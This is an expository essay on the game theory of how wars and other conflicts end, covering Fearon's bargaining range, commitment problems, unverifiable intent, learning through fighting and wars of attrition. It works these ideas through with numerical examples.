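# How conflicts end when no party can verify another's intentions

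## What ending a conflict requires, and what cannot be verified

War termination is the study of how wars end. Much of its theory comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The same reasoning applies to any contest in which each party decides for itself whether to fight, stop or start again. The parties can be states, rebel groups or companies.

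Fighting kills people and destroys property. Whatever division of territory or power a war finally produces, the parties could have agreed on it at the outset and kept what the fighting consumed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon made their failure to do so the central question about war. He pointed out that the question arises even when one side wanted the war and won it, since the winner also suffered losses. The familiar answers, that no world government exists to prevent wars or that the attacker expected to profit, explain why fighting can look attractive but not why the parties failed to find a deal that both would have liked better.

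### The settlement range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60 per cent chance of taking all of it, and the fighting costs each of them 10. Fighting is worth 50 to A (60 less 10), so A accepts any share of 50 or more. It is worth 30 to B (40 less 10), so B accepts any split that leaves A 70 or less. Both therefore accept any split that gives A between 50 and 70. Fearon's general form sets the prize at 1, A's chance of winning at *p* and the costs of fighting at *c*A and *c*B. The range then runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B, and its width is the sum of the two costs. Fearon measures these costs relative to how much each party values the prize, so a party that cares little about it has high costs even if the damage would be slight.

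If A grows stronger and its chance rises to 80 per cent, the range moves to between 70 and 90 but is still 20 wide. According to an essay from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC, 2025), power affects who gains more from a settlement, not how likely war is. A weak party has reason to concede more, but on these numbers it has no reason to fight.

The result assumes that there is some true probability that A wins, that the parties do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the prize is divisible. Fearon doubted that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because parties can add money or other issues to the bargain, or draw lots, as mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. But Baliga and Sjöström (2024) note in *Causes of War* that the parties may be unable to bind themselves to respect the result of a coin toss. There may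 also be no bargaining range where pride or ideology rules out every compromise.

Fearon defended two explanations for why parties miss the range when it exists. One is private information, combined with a reason to misrepresent it. Each party knows things about itself that others do not, such as the quality of its army, the losses it will bear and its aims. Game theorists call these facts the party's type, and say that information is incomplete when at least one party does not know another's type. Suppose A now believes its chance of winning is 80 per cent, while B puts its own at 60. A holds out for 70 and B for 50, so a prize of 100 cannot satisfy both. In general, the range disappears when the sum of the two estimates exceeds 100 per cent by more than the total costs.

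Something close to this happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. The Japanese had much better intelligence, but they could not use it to persuade the Russians. The Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

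More generally, talk fails because a party that will fight and one that is bluffing would use the same words to get the best terms. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

A party may also knowingly risk war. In a variant of the first example, A is unsure whether B's costs are 10 or 30, with a 60 per cent chance that they are 30. If A demands 70, B accepts in either case. If A demands 90, B accepts only if its costs are 30, and otherwise they fight. The larger demand gives A 90 with probability 0.6 and a war worth 50 with probability 0.4, an average of 74. That is more than the certain 70, so A demands 90 and accepts a 40 per cent chance of a war that both would rather avoid.

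Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem. A party would gain from promising future restraint, but it will later have reason to break the promise, so nobody believes it. This problem remains even when the parties know everything about each other.

### Stopping and holding

The range calculation also applies during a war. Past losses can't be recovered, so each party compares a settlement now with what it expects from further fighting. Wittman (1979), in *How a War Ends*, treated the end of a war as this kind of calculation, in which the war continues unless both sides believe a settlement would make them better off. For any number of parties, the condition for stopping is that every party whose consent is needed expects at least as much from stopping now as from fighting on.

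Wittman concluded from his analysis that reducing hostilities can make a settlement less likely and so prolong the war. One reason may be that it shrinks the range of settlements both parties would accept. If each party's losses from further fighting drop from 10 to 2, A's minimum rises to 58 and the most that B will concede falls to 62, which narrows the range from 20 to 4.

Real endings fit this account less neatly. In *Rational Models and the Ending of Wars*, Mitchell and Nicholson (1983) examined the end of the Boer War, in which the parties accepted essentially the same terms that had been available long before. Something other than the terms must have changed. The parties may have revised what they expected from the fighting, or come to believe that the other side would keep its word. Wittman's condition is compatible with either explanation, which limits how much it explains in a given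 case.

For parties to keep an agreement to stop, the conflict must also meet the holding condition, which is that once the others have stopped, no party expects to gain by resuming. A conflict can meet the stopping condition and fail this one. In this example, the prize is still 100 and the costs are still 10 each, but attacking by surprise now gives an advantage. A wins with a probability of 60 per cent in open fighting, 80 per cent if it attacks first and 40 per cent if B does. Both would agree to stop and split the prize 60 to 40, because open fighting is worth only 50 to A and 30 to B. Once the other side has lowered its guard, however, a surprise attack is worth 70 to A and 50 to B. No split can remove both temptations, because A would need at least 70 and B at least 50, and the prize is only 100.

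Fearon's general rule is that no self-enforcing peace exists when striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. He compares the parties to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and each knows that the other has the same preferences. Repeated dealings do not solve the problem, since the one who trusts wrongly may not live to punish the betrayal.

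Fearon judges that parties rarely face advantages that large. Even European leaders in July 1914, who held extreme views about the value of striking first, did not reason that one side would attack whatever the terms. More commonly, a first-strike advantage narrows the range of terms both sides would accept and makes the other obstacles harder to overcome. The holding condition can also fail without a first-strike advantage, when one party expects to grow much stronger later.

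### Four things a party may be unable to check

A party may be unable to check an opponent's costs, its capability, its past actions or its intent, and these do unequal harm.

Ignorance of the other side's costs is the smallest obstacle to a settlement. If both parties agree that A would win with a probability of 60 per cent, a mediator can propose a split of 60 to 40. Baliga and Sjöström explain that both will accept, whatever their private costs, because a certain 60 is better for A than a 60 per cent chance of 100 minus the cost of fighting. When neither side gains from striking first, the split is self-enforcing and needs no binding treaty.

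Uncertainty about strength is a more serious problem. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, studied every bargaining procedure in which either side can reject a deal at any stage and fight, whoever makes the offers and in whatever order. When the parties are uncertain only about how much damage war would do to each side, some procedures avoid war altogether. When they are uncertain about relative strength and war would do fairly little damage, every procedure leaves some chance of war. A strong party will settle only for a large share. If claiming to be strong were enough to get one, weak parties would make the same claim, so the larger share has to come with a risk of war that a weak party would not accept. Fey and Ramsay found that war can still be avoided if a third country or an international organisation subsidises the settlement.

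Past actions are sometimes obscure too. In the 1750s British and French forces clashed in the Ohio River Valley because local commanders made decisions that neither government had foreseen. Baliga and Sjöström use the case to show how two governments that did not want a war could be unable to back down. A party can also misperceive what its opponent did, or misunderstand what the opponent saw. Still, an action has already happened, and troops, ships and wreckage leave traces an investigator can look for.

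Intent is what a party would do if it had the chance, and it is the hardest of the four to check. Fighting tests an army's strength and a population's endurance, but not what a party would do with an opportunity it has never had. Parties also gain by misrepresenting their intent. An aggressor wants to look harmless until it is ready, and a peaceful party may want to look dangerous so that others leave it alone, so an observer cannot simply discount reassuring words and believe threatening ones. Intent can also change after a party has shown it honestly. A new leader can reverse a plan in an afternoon, whereas an inspector who counts a hundred missiles can estimate how fast the other side could build more.

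Doubt about intent can cause a war among parties who all want peace. Baliga and Sjöström model two parties that each choose whether to attack, where striking first brings an advantage and each knows only its own cost of attacking. There is a small chance that a party is the kind that attacks no matter what. A peaceful party with a very low cost then attacks because it fears the other is that kind. This raises the overall chance of being attacked, so parties with somewhat higher costs attack too, and so on up the scale. Under some assumptions every type ends up attacking, although every type would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap, after Thomas Hobbes, who thought the wicked might well be fewer than the righteous but saw no way of telling them apart.

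### Can behaviour reveal intent?

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato holds that this kind of doubt never goes away. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), he argued that neither a state's domestic character nor its conduct is a reliable basis for judging its intentions. He laid out the steps of the argument in a 2015 *International Security* policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*.

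He argued there that knowing a state's goals is not enough to know its intentions, because a state that only wants security may plan to get it by eliminating its rivals. Goals are also hard to establish, and historians with access to the archives still dispute whether Imperial Germany sought security or hegemony. Deep arms cuts would be informative, but great powers seldom make them because cuts leave a state exposed and can look like weakness. Buying only defensive weapons is not a clear sign either; delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree on which weapons were defensive. A state's record is a guide to its intentions only while the same leader pursues the same goals in the same circumstances.

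Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) answered him in *Correspondence*. Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd maintain that behaviour still carries information, relying on the idea of a costly signal. An act is more informative the less willing a party with other intentions would be to perform it. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive, and B then withdraws troops from the border. If a peaceful B would do this nine times in ten and an aggressive B three times in ten, then by Bayes' rule A should now put the chance that B is peaceful at 75 per cent. Baliga and Sjöström credit earlier work by Kydd with showing that costly signals can improve the outcome of the Hobbesian trap, though they think only a binding treaty removes it in general.

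Much of the disagreement is about how much confidence a decision requires. Suppose A expects 50 from fighting on, 60 from a halt that B respects and 30 from a halt that B breaks. A does better to stop if it thinks the chance that B will respect the halt is at least two thirds. At even odds, A would have fought on. After the withdrawal, A puts the chance at three quarters and stops, even though there is still one chance in four that B will break the halt. A party deciding whether to stop may therefore not need certainty, even if Rosato is right that certainty is out of reach. A would need more confidence if it had more to lose from betrayal. If a broken halt were worth 0 to A, for example, the threshold would rise to five sixths, and the same withdrawal would no longer be enough for A to stop.

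This calculation does not affect Rosato's argument about the future. The 75 per cent applies to B on the day it withdrew its troops, but the holding condition has to be met for as long as the halt lasts, and no signal B can send today binds its next government. Rosato seems to be right about this, at least where only the parties' intent prevents a new war.

Rosato's own cases suggest that something other than trust often ends a conflict. In a later book he extended his claim to relationships that others describe as trusting, including Britain and the United States during their rapprochement and the Soviet Union and the United States at the end of the Cold War. He found that the governments mistrusted each other and competed for advantage throughout. If he is right, the Cold War wound down even though neither power believed in the other's good intentions.

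### Opponents who are unpredictable by design

So far, parties have had intentions and concealed them. In some conflicts, though, a party does better by choosing at random, so that nobody can predict its next action. Suppose a defender has two depots, worth 60 and 30, and enough troops to guard only one. A raider can attack one depot and gets nothing if it is guarded. If the defender follows any predictable pattern, the raider can attack whichever depot is unguarded. The defender does best by choosing at random, with a two-thirds chance of guarding the larger depot. A raid on the larger depot then gains an average of 20 (a third of 60), and so does a raid on the smaller one (two thirds of 30), so the raider gains nothing by favoring either. By the same logic, the raider does best by also choosing at random, with a one-third chance of attacking the larger depot.

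Game theorists call such a plan a mixed strategy. It chooses among actions with set probabilities, so that opponents can predict the odds but not the action. Read literally, this means the commander rolls a die, which few commanders do. The game theorist John Harsanyi offered another reading, in which each party chooses definitely, based on small private facts that its opponent does not see. The raider picks the smaller depot tonight because the road is dry and its best driver knows the way. The defender knows neither fact, so the choice looks random. Harsanyi showed that in nearly all games, as these private differences become very small, the parties' behaviour comes arbitrarily close to the odds of the mixed strategy. Baliga and Sjöström use the same structure in a model where a party makes an aggressive move whenever its private cost of doing so is below a cut-off. If costs are equally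 likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 30 and the cut-off is 10, opponents face a one-in-three chance of aggression, even though the party never randomises.

In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) applied this kind of uncertainty to the outbreak of wars. He argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war began is rather like explaining why a coin came up heads.

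The two readings differ in what an opponent could find out. A spy in Harsanyi's raiding party could learn about the road and the driver and predict tonight's target, while a spy beside a commander who rolls a die learns only the odds until the die has fallen. This difference matters less for the decision to stop than one might expect, because the stopping and holding conditions depend on what each party expects to gain or lose, and a party can work that out from odds. A halt may therefore still be possible when nobody can foresee an opponent's next move, even in principle.

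A halt requires something that makes resuming the fight unattractive or impossible, whatever the opponent intends. Three conditions might do this. A party may lose the power to fight. It may face a residual deterrent, which is its opponent's remaining capacity to retaliate after an attack. Or all the parties may believe they would lose more than they gain by fighting, and each may know that the others believe this too.

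## Learning an opponent's strength by fighting

Some wars start because both sides expect to do well, and fighting can end them by changing those expectations. In the earlier example, A put its chance of winning at 80 per cent and B put its own at 60, so no split of the prize could satisfy both. Suppose a few indecisive battles lower A's estimate to 70 per cent and B's to 50. If fighting still costs each side 10, A will now accept 60 and B will accept 40. They still disagree about their chances, since the two estimates add up to 120 per cent, but they can settle because the excess of 20 is no larger than their combined cost of fighting.

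### How expectations converge

*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) bases its theory of how wars end on this idea. In its model, two states fight over a series of military objectives, one battle at a time, and take turns proposing how to divide the prize. A state that captures every objective dictates the terms. Only one state knows how likely each side is to win a battle. The other can learn from battle results, which its opponent cannot fake but which depend a good deal on luck. It can also learn from its opponent's offers and refusals, though these may be meant to mislead.

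A later note by Slantchev (2006), which corrects the original paper of the same title, gives a numerical example. The uninformed state initially believes there is a 10 per cent chance that its opponent is strong. It would win 15 per cent of its battles against a strong opponent and 75 per cent against a weaker one. By Bayes' rule, losing a battle raises this estimate to 27 per cent, and winning one lowers it to 2 per cent. If the state instead makes an offer that only a weaker opponent would accept, a refusal raises the estimate from 10 to 100 per cent. Bargaining can therefore reveal more than a battle, provided a weaker opponent really would accept the offer.

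Fighting stops when the parties' beliefs are close enough that neither expects to gain by holding out for better terms. According to Slantchev, it is enough for them to agree on how likely the various outcomes are, even if neither believes it is losing, which is why many wars end in a settlement while both armies can still fight.

Models with other rules lead to much the same conclusion. In *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting*, Powell (2004) treated war as a costly process in which the states risk military collapse. The uninformed state raises its offer after each refusal, and weaker opponents accept sooner. In *The Dynamics of Bargaining and War*, Filson and Werner (2007) returned to their 2002 model, in which battles also use up limited resources. A battle in this model changes the balance of power as well as the parties' beliefs about it. Slantchev points out that they had solved the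 2002 model only for wars of at most two battles.

In 2006, Slantchev corrected a mistake in his original solution. In that solution, a weak opponent accepts the first offer, a moderately strong one makes a counteroffer that the other state accepts, and a strong one makes a demand that is sure to fail. But only a moderately strong opponent would make that counteroffer, so making it reveals the opponent's strength, and the other state will insist on harder terms. Slantchev had calculated the terms as if the other state were still unsure of the opponent's strength. In the corrected solution, moderately strong opponents that are patient enough copy the strong ones by making demands that are sure to fail. He maintains that his main conclusions still hold, and adds that beliefs can come close enough for peace before all the private information is revealed.

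### Why offers stop separating the weak from the strong

*Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon 2007) centres on the danger of revealing how strong one is. Fearon wanted to explain why wars often go on for months or years without either side making an offer that has any chance of success. In his model, a government and a rebel group dispute a yearly revenue. The government makes an offer in each period, and if the rebels refuse it, the two sides fight until the next offer. Strong rebels can hold out for ever, while weak rebels face a constant hazard rate of defeat, λ, which is the chance per unit of time that the government defeats them, given that it has not done so yet. Only the rebels know which type they are. Nobody enforces agreements, so the government can always lower its offer later.

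Suppose the revenue is 1 a year. During the war the government collects 0.5, the rebels collect 0.3 (Fearon's *r*), and the remaining 0.2 is wasted (his σ). Both sides discount the future at 5 per cent a year (ρ = 0.05), so an income of 0.3 a year for ever is worth 6 today. Weak rebels face defeat at a rate of λ = 0.25 a year, so they would last four years on average. The government initially believes there is an 80 per cent chance that the rebels are weak.

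Strong rebels can collect 0.3 a year for as long as they like, so they will not settle for less. Weak rebels collect the same amount while they survive but will eventually lose everything. Fighting to the end is worth only 1 to them, the same as a secure income of 0.05 a year.

The government would like to make an offer in between, such as 0.15 a year, that weak rebels accept and strong ones refuse. But if the rebels accept 0.15, the government knows that they are weak. The following month it can cut the payment to 0.05, and they can do no better than accept. Economists call this the ratchet effect. If the rebels refused, the government would conclude that they were strong and offer 0.3 next. By fighting for one more month, with a 2 per cent risk of defeat, weak rebels could get a deal worth 6 instead of one worth 1.

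The government could try to make up for the later cut by paying more at the start. If it makes offers once a month, Fearon's condition implies a first payment of about 195 times what the rebels earn in a month of fighting. Strong rebels would take that payment and then return to war. Fearon proves that once offers are frequent enough, any payment large enough to win over weak rebels is one that strong rebels would also accept. More frequent offers make the problem worse because the government can go back on a generous deal sooner.

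Weak rebels can reject any offer that strong rebels would reject, but they are less likely to survive the fighting. The government therefore makes offers it knows both types will reject, and watches whether the rebels survive. Each year they survive reduces the odds that they are weak by the same proportion. In the example, the government's belief that they are weak falls from 80 per cent to 53 per cent after five years and 25 per cent after ten.

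### How long the fighting lasts

Eventually the government is no longer confident enough of victory to keep fighting. Another year of war wastes 0.2. If the government wins, it saves the 0.3 a year that it would otherwise pay the rebels, and that saving is worth 6. When it believes the rebels are weak with probability *p*, it wins at a rate of 0.25*p* a year, so fighting gains it 1.5*p* a year on average. It should stop when this falls to 0.2, which happens at *p* = 0.13. In Fearon's notation the threshold is

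p* = ρσ / (λr).

A government that starts below this threshold offers 0.3 a year at once, and there is no war. Above it, the war can last at most

T = (1/λ) ln[ (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − p*) / p*) ],

where *p* is now the government's initial belief. In the example, the odds that the rebels are weak have to fall from 4 to about 0.15, a factor of 26, and this takes 13 years. Strong rebels always fight for the whole period. Weak rebels usually lose before it is over, so the expected length of the war is shorter:

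(1 − p)T + (1/λ) × (p − p*) / (1 − p*).

This comes to about 5.7 years. The rebels have a 77 per cent chance of being defeated, which ends the war, and a 23 per cent chance of surviving to get the settlement. About one in eight surviving groups is weak but lucky.

Both types accept the final offer, so the government learns nothing from their acceptance and gains no new reason to resume the war. The settlement meets the holding condition without outside enforcement, as long as the rebels keep the strength that got them those terms. If they had to disarm, the government might soon be tempted to attack.

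Weak rebels gain only slightly by fighting. They have only a 4 per cent chance of lasting 13 years, and fighting from the outset is worth about 1.1 to them, compared with 1 if they reveal their weakness. Fearon assumes that the government has all the bargaining power once it knows that the rebels are weak. If weak rebels could count on about 0.055 a year after exposure instead of 0.05, they would rather settle at the start than fight for 13 years. Fearon shows that in such intermediate cases weak rebels may sometimes accept an early offer and otherwise fight, so the government learns the rebels' strength partly from their response to offers and partly from how long they survive.

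### When settlements are binding

Fearon believed that the war in his model lasted a long time because the government could go back on a deal. If the government could commit to whatever deal the rebels accepted, he wrote, the length of the fighting would fall toward zero as the time between offers got shorter.

His reasoning follows the Coase conjecture in economics, which concerns a seller who cannot promise never to cut the price. In war, if a low offer fails, the government concludes that the rebels are probably strong and wants to raise the offer immediately. Weak rebels expect this, so they refuse the low offer too. The government gains almost nothing from starting low, so it offers enough to satisfy strong rebels right away.

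Baliga and Sjöström (2023), in *Long Wars*, showed that this can fail even when settlements bind both sides, because a government, unlike a seller, can fight to the finish. In the example, fighting to the finish is worth about 16.7 to a government that thinks the rebels are 80 per cent likely to be weak. Paying the rebels 0.3 a year would leave it with 0.7 a year, which is worth 14. The government will therefore not offer 0.3 at the start, even if it could make further offers quickly, and strong rebels will not accept less.

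Baliga and Sjöström call the general version the lemons condition. It holds when the uninformed party's expected gain from a fight to the finish, plus a strong opponent's expected gain from it, exceeds the whole prize. Here the government expects 16.7 and strong rebels expect 6, a total of 22.7, while the revenue is worth 20. Fighting also wastes resources, so the two sides cannot both get what they expect. The total can exceed the prize because most of the government's expected gain comes from the chance that the rebels are weak, while strong rebels know they are strong. The condition would not hold if the government put that chance below 48 per cent.

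The name comes from the economist George Akerlof's account of the market for used cars, in which "lemons" are bad ones. A buyer who suspects that a car is probably a lemon will not pay what the owner of a good car would accept, so good cars go unsold. Similarly, a government that thinks the rebels are probably weak will not offer terms that strong rebels would accept. Fighting gradually changes the government's mind, whereas refusing to buy a car gives the buyer no better evidence of its quality.

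The main theorem in *Long Wars* sets a lower bound on the duration of a war with a strong opponent. The bound holds however short the time between offers, and in every Nash equilibrium, meaning any combination of strategies in which no party could do better by changing only its own. In the example, a war with strong rebels has at least a 55 per cent chance of lasting a year or more, and at least a 39 per cent chance of lasting two years or more. Baliga and Sjöström also construct an equilibrium in which the uninformed side offers nothing until it is pessimistic enough to settle, which would take nearly six years in the example.

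In *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, Fearon and Jin (2021) acknowledge that an earlier version of Fearon's paper analysed binding settlements incorrectly. They too find that war can be long when only the rebels know their own strength. But enforcement still matters, because weak rebels need not fear the ratchet effect when a deal is binding, and some of them settle early. By Fearon and Jin's formula, war in the example lasts at most about 6.7 years when deals are binding and offers are rapid, roughly half the maximum when the government can go back on a deal.

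But if the rebels' only secret is what fighting costs them, the Coase conjecture holds. In one case Fearon and Jin calculate, the government makes an offer every month, and war lasts less than two months on average and never more than three. With daily offers, it lasts a few days at most. When they give strong rebels a 51 per cent chance of winning any decisive victory and weak rebels 49 per cent, the average war lasts 4.4 months and the longest nine. In a third case, where the government would need a year on average to defeat weak rebels and could never defeat strong ones, the average war lasts about 15 months and the longest almost three years. Fey and Ramsay compared costs and strength with similar results, but they treated war as a single event and so could not say how long it would last.

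### Why the strong do not simply prove it

Strong rebels lose years of peace because they cannot convince the government of their strength. If they had evidence that the government could check, they might be expected to show it. Suppose there are three kinds of group, able to hold out for two, five or ten years, and each can prove how long it would last. The ten-year group would benefit from doing so. The government would then know that any group that stayed silent could last five years at most, so the five-year group would also benefit from proving its strength. Only the two-year group would have nothing to gain, so the government could identify it by its silence.

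This fails when proving strength would reduce it. Baliga and Sjöström, drawing on work by the political scientist Barbara Walter, give the example of a rebel group with secret sources of money. If the group reveals who pays for its weapons, the government can try to cut off the funds. Suppose that in the earlier example this disclosure would make a strong group as easy to defeat as a weak one. Its prospects in a war would drop from 6 to 1, and the government would have no reason to offer it more than a weak group gets. Strong rebels then stay silent, as weak ones do, so the government cannot tell which it faces.

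Conditional disclosure could remove this obstacle in some cases. The rebels might open their accounts to an inspector whom both sides trust, who would tell the government only whether the rebels could survive, not how. The inspector would have to be able to judge military strength and keep a secret. Alternatively, the rebels could hand over the evidence only after the government had committed to pay 0.3 a year if the evidence held up. This works only if the government cannot break its promise once it knows where the rebels' money comes from. If it can, disclosure exposes the rebels to the same kind of loss as accepting a low offer, and they will keep quiet.

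### How well learning explains real wars

Real negotiations look more like Fearon's model than like steady haggling. Fearon and Jin describe findings by historians and political scientists that parties in civil and interstate wars fight for long periods over incompatible aims, then turn suddenly to serious talks. Battles do surprisingly little to change those aims. Fearon and Jin's model produces the same pattern when the government can go back on a deal, because neither side expects any offer to succeed until the rebels have survived long enough. If deals are binding, settlement is most likely either at the start or after a long fight, and unlikely in between.

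Such a resemblance is weak evidence for the theory. Under assumptions that Fearon and Jin consider reasonable, their model produces average and maximum durations close to those of real wars, but they say the model is too simple for a numerical fit to mean much. Fearon did not claim that the ratchet effect explains more wars than rival explanations do. Leaders who misjudge a complicated military situation would also fight for a while and then settle. So would parties that distrust each other's promises, if something later made the promises enforceable.

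The explanations lead to different advice for outsiders. If the leaders have misjudged the situation, better military analysis from a neutral party may bring their estimates together. Such analysis would help less if weak rebels are deliberately imitating strong ones, and Fearon suggests that outsiders should then try to guarantee the settlement.

The formulas only partly support the common objection that a government should learn within a few years whether it can win, so learning cannot explain very long wars. The table varies only the rate at which the government defeats weak rebels and keeps the rest of the example the same.

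| Defeat rate of weak rebels (λ, per year) | Threshold p* | Longest possible war | Expected war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.03 | 4.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 13.0 years | 5.7 years |
| 0.08 | 0.42 | 21.5 years | 12.5 years |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 13.9 years | 10.8 years |
| 0.04 | 0.83 | no war | no war |

When weak rebels are easy to defeat, the government learns quickly. When they are very hard to defeat, it has so little to gain from trying that it settles early or does not fight at all. The longest wars occur when weak rebels are moderately hard to defeat, but if fighting wastes 0.2 a year, none can last longer than about 21.5 years. If fighting wasted only 0.05 a year, as it might in a small insurgency in a remote region, the upper limit would be four times as high. But for learning to explain a war of that length, what the rebels originally hid about their strength would still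 have to matter decades later, after their leaders, weapons and backers had changed. A commitment problem, which learning does not solve, seems a more natural explanation for such a long war.

The table also suggests how outside help could prolong a war. Suppose a foreign backer trains weak rebels, and their defeat rate falls from 0.25 to 0.08 a year. The war's expected length more than doubles, because the government still thinks victory is worth pursuing but needs longer to find out whether it is possible. Aid that lowered the rate to 0.04 would lead the government to settle at once. Baliga and Sjöström similarly argue that, when settlements are binding, support for a weak party has to be overwhelming to be sure of helping it, and that more limited support may backfire.

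Fighting is also less informative when a party is hiding its aims. *Slow to Learn*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, examines uncertainty about how much one side wants to conquer the other. If the bargaining consists of a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, this uncertainty has the same effect as uncertainty about who would win. But when the parties bargain while they fight, the usual convergence fails and the different types of opponent do not fully separate. Part of the reason may be that fighting tests strength, not intent. After 13 years, the government in Fearon's example has good reason to think that it cannot defeat the rebels, but it may have learned little about whether they would stop at the territory they hold.

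## Quitting at random times in a war of attrition

Two parties may know exactly how strong the other is and how much it loses by fighting, and still fight, each hoping that the other will give up first. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Each party keeps losing something while it stays in, and the last to quit takes the prize. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, credit the model to the biologist John Maynard Smith, who used it in 1974 to study contests between animals. Economists have since applied it to price wars. Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, also mentions consumer boycotts, protest movements and the Western Front of the First World War.

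### How fast each party has to quit

Suppose the prize is worth 12 to each party, and each loses 1 for every month it stays in. A fixed quitting date does not work if the opponent knows it. If B knew that A would quit after five months, B would hold out slightly longer, losing about 5 to win 12. A would then lose 5 with no chance of winning, so it should quit at once.

A can avoid this by quitting at random. Let λ be A's monthly hazard rate of quitting. Let *v* be the value of the prize to B and *c* be B's monthly cost. By staying in a little longer, B pays at a rate of *c* and wins *v* at a rate of λ. It is indifferent between staying and quitting when λ*v* equals *c*, which gives

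λ = c / v.

In the example, A quits at a rate of 1/12 a month, which gives it about an 8 per cent chance of quitting in any given month. B would never quit if A always quit faster than this, and would quit at once if A always quit more slowly. B has to quit at the same rate to keep A indifferent between quitting and continuing.

The fight ends as soon as either party quits, so their quitting rates add up to 1/6 a month and the expected length is six months. Over six months the parties spend 12 between them, the full value of the prize, so on average neither does better than if it had quit on the first day. About 14 per cent of fights last more than a year and 2 per cent more than two years.

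Quitting is always worth exactly as much to each party as fighting on, so both meet the stopping condition throughout. The condition therefore gives no way to predict when this war will end.

The model also has other equilibria. If both parties expect B to give way, A never quits and B quits at once, and neither would gain by doing anything else. According to Gieczewski's summary, the parties quit at the same rates in every equilibrium once the fight is under way. The equilibria differ in the chance that one party quits right at the start, which can be anything from zero to one. The equilibrium with no quitting at the start seems natural when nothing distinguishes the parties, but the basic model does not determine which equilibrium they will play.

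### Why the party with more at stake quits faster

In the formula, A's quitting rate depends on how much B loses by continuing and how much B values the prize. Oddly, this means the party that values the prize more can be the more likely to lose. Suppose the prize is worth 24 to A and still 12 to B, and each loses 1 a month by continuing. A has to quit at a rate of 1/12 per month to keep B indifferent, while B has to quit at only 1/24 per month to keep A indifferent. A therefore quits at twice B's rate and wins only one time in three, even though it values the prize twice as much.

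The arithmetic is correct, but real parties seem unlikely to behave this way. Gieczewski calls the prediction implausible and considers the mixed equilibrium a sensible choice only when the parties are alike. A's rate of quitting keeps B indifferent, but A is indifferent too, so it has no reason of its own to choose that rate.

### A small chance that a party never quits

Game theorists often deal with the many equilibria by assuming that each party has a small chance of being stubborn, meaning it will never quit. David Kreps and Robert Wilson used this idea in 1982 to study how established firms deter new competitors, and Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul applied it to bargaining in 2000. A stubborn party may be rational, for example if it profits from the fighting.

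Return to the equal parties, and suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of being stubborn. B does not know which type A is, so what matters to B is A's overall quitting rate, which still has to be 1/12. The chance that A has not quit by month *t* is then e^(−*t*/12). Only stubborn parties are left when this chance has fallen to 5 per cent, which happens at

T = 12 ln(1 / 0.05) ≈ 36 months.

Ordinary parties make up a shrinking share of those still fighting, so they have to quit faster and faster to keep the overall quitting rate constant. By month 36, every ordinary party has quit or won.

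Now suppose A has a 5 per cent chance of being stubborn and B a 10 per cent chance. At the normal rate, an ordinary B would certainly have quit by about month 28 and an ordinary A by month 36. But if B were still there after month 28, A would know that B was stubborn, and an ordinary A would have no reason to stay. Both must therefore reach the point of certainty at the same time, which requires A to quit at the very start with a probability of one half. If A is still there a moment later, the chance that it is stubborn has doubled to 10 per cent, the same as B's. With equal costs and prizes, the probability that the side less likely to be stubborn quits at once is 1 minus the ratio of the smaller chance of stubbornness to the larger.

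That initial chance is worth 6 to an ordinary B, half the value of the prize, while an ordinary A expects nothing. If A had no chance of being stubborn, it would quit immediately, however small B's chance was. A reputation for stubbornness can therefore be valuable even when it is probably false. Such a reputation is also a weak basis for prediction, since an outsider could hardly tell a 5 per cent chance of stubbornness from a 10 per cent one.

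Adding stubborn types also reverses the odd result for unequal parties. If A values the prize at 24, B values it at 12 and each has a 5 per cent chance of being stubborn, the probability that B quits at once is 78 per cent. A's chance of winning rises from one in three to about 85 per cent. If each has only a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn, the probability that B quits at once is 90 per cent.

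A fight can last a long time even when neither party is stubborn. If two equal parties each have a 5 per cent chance of being stubborn, neither is stubborn in 90 per cent of cases, and these fights still last about five and a half months on average. Neither party gives way at the start, because its opponent might soon give up. In one case in 400 both are stubborn, and they never stop unless something other than quitting ends the war.

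A decisive battle might end the waiting, but Kim, Kim and Kim found in *Equilibrium in a war of attrition with an option to fight decisively* that parties still delay, at a loss to themselves, even when either can force such a battle. In their model, the battle takes place at a critical time unless someone has resigned by then. In *Resource inequality in the war of attrition*, the party with fewer resources tries to build a reputation for wealth by fighting on until it has used up what it has.

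### What an observer can infer

In the basic model, the hazard rate is constant, so a war expected to last six months on its first day is still expected to last another six months after five years of fighting. A long war is therefore not evidence that the parties are unusually determined.

If some parties may be stubborn, the observer can learn something from a long war. The table shows how the odds change when each side starts with a 5 per cent chance of being stubborn.

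| Months of fighting | Chance that a given party is stubborn | Chance that both are ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 90% |
| 12 | 14% | 75% |
| 24 | 37% | 40% |
| 30 | 61% | 15% |
| 36 | 100% | 0% |

An observer who concluded after a year that the parties would never give up would probably be wrong about both. After two and a half years, that conclusion would more likely than not be right about each party. The government's beliefs shift in much the same way in Fearon's model, but there the government has to defeat weak rebels, whereas ordinary parties here leave by choice.

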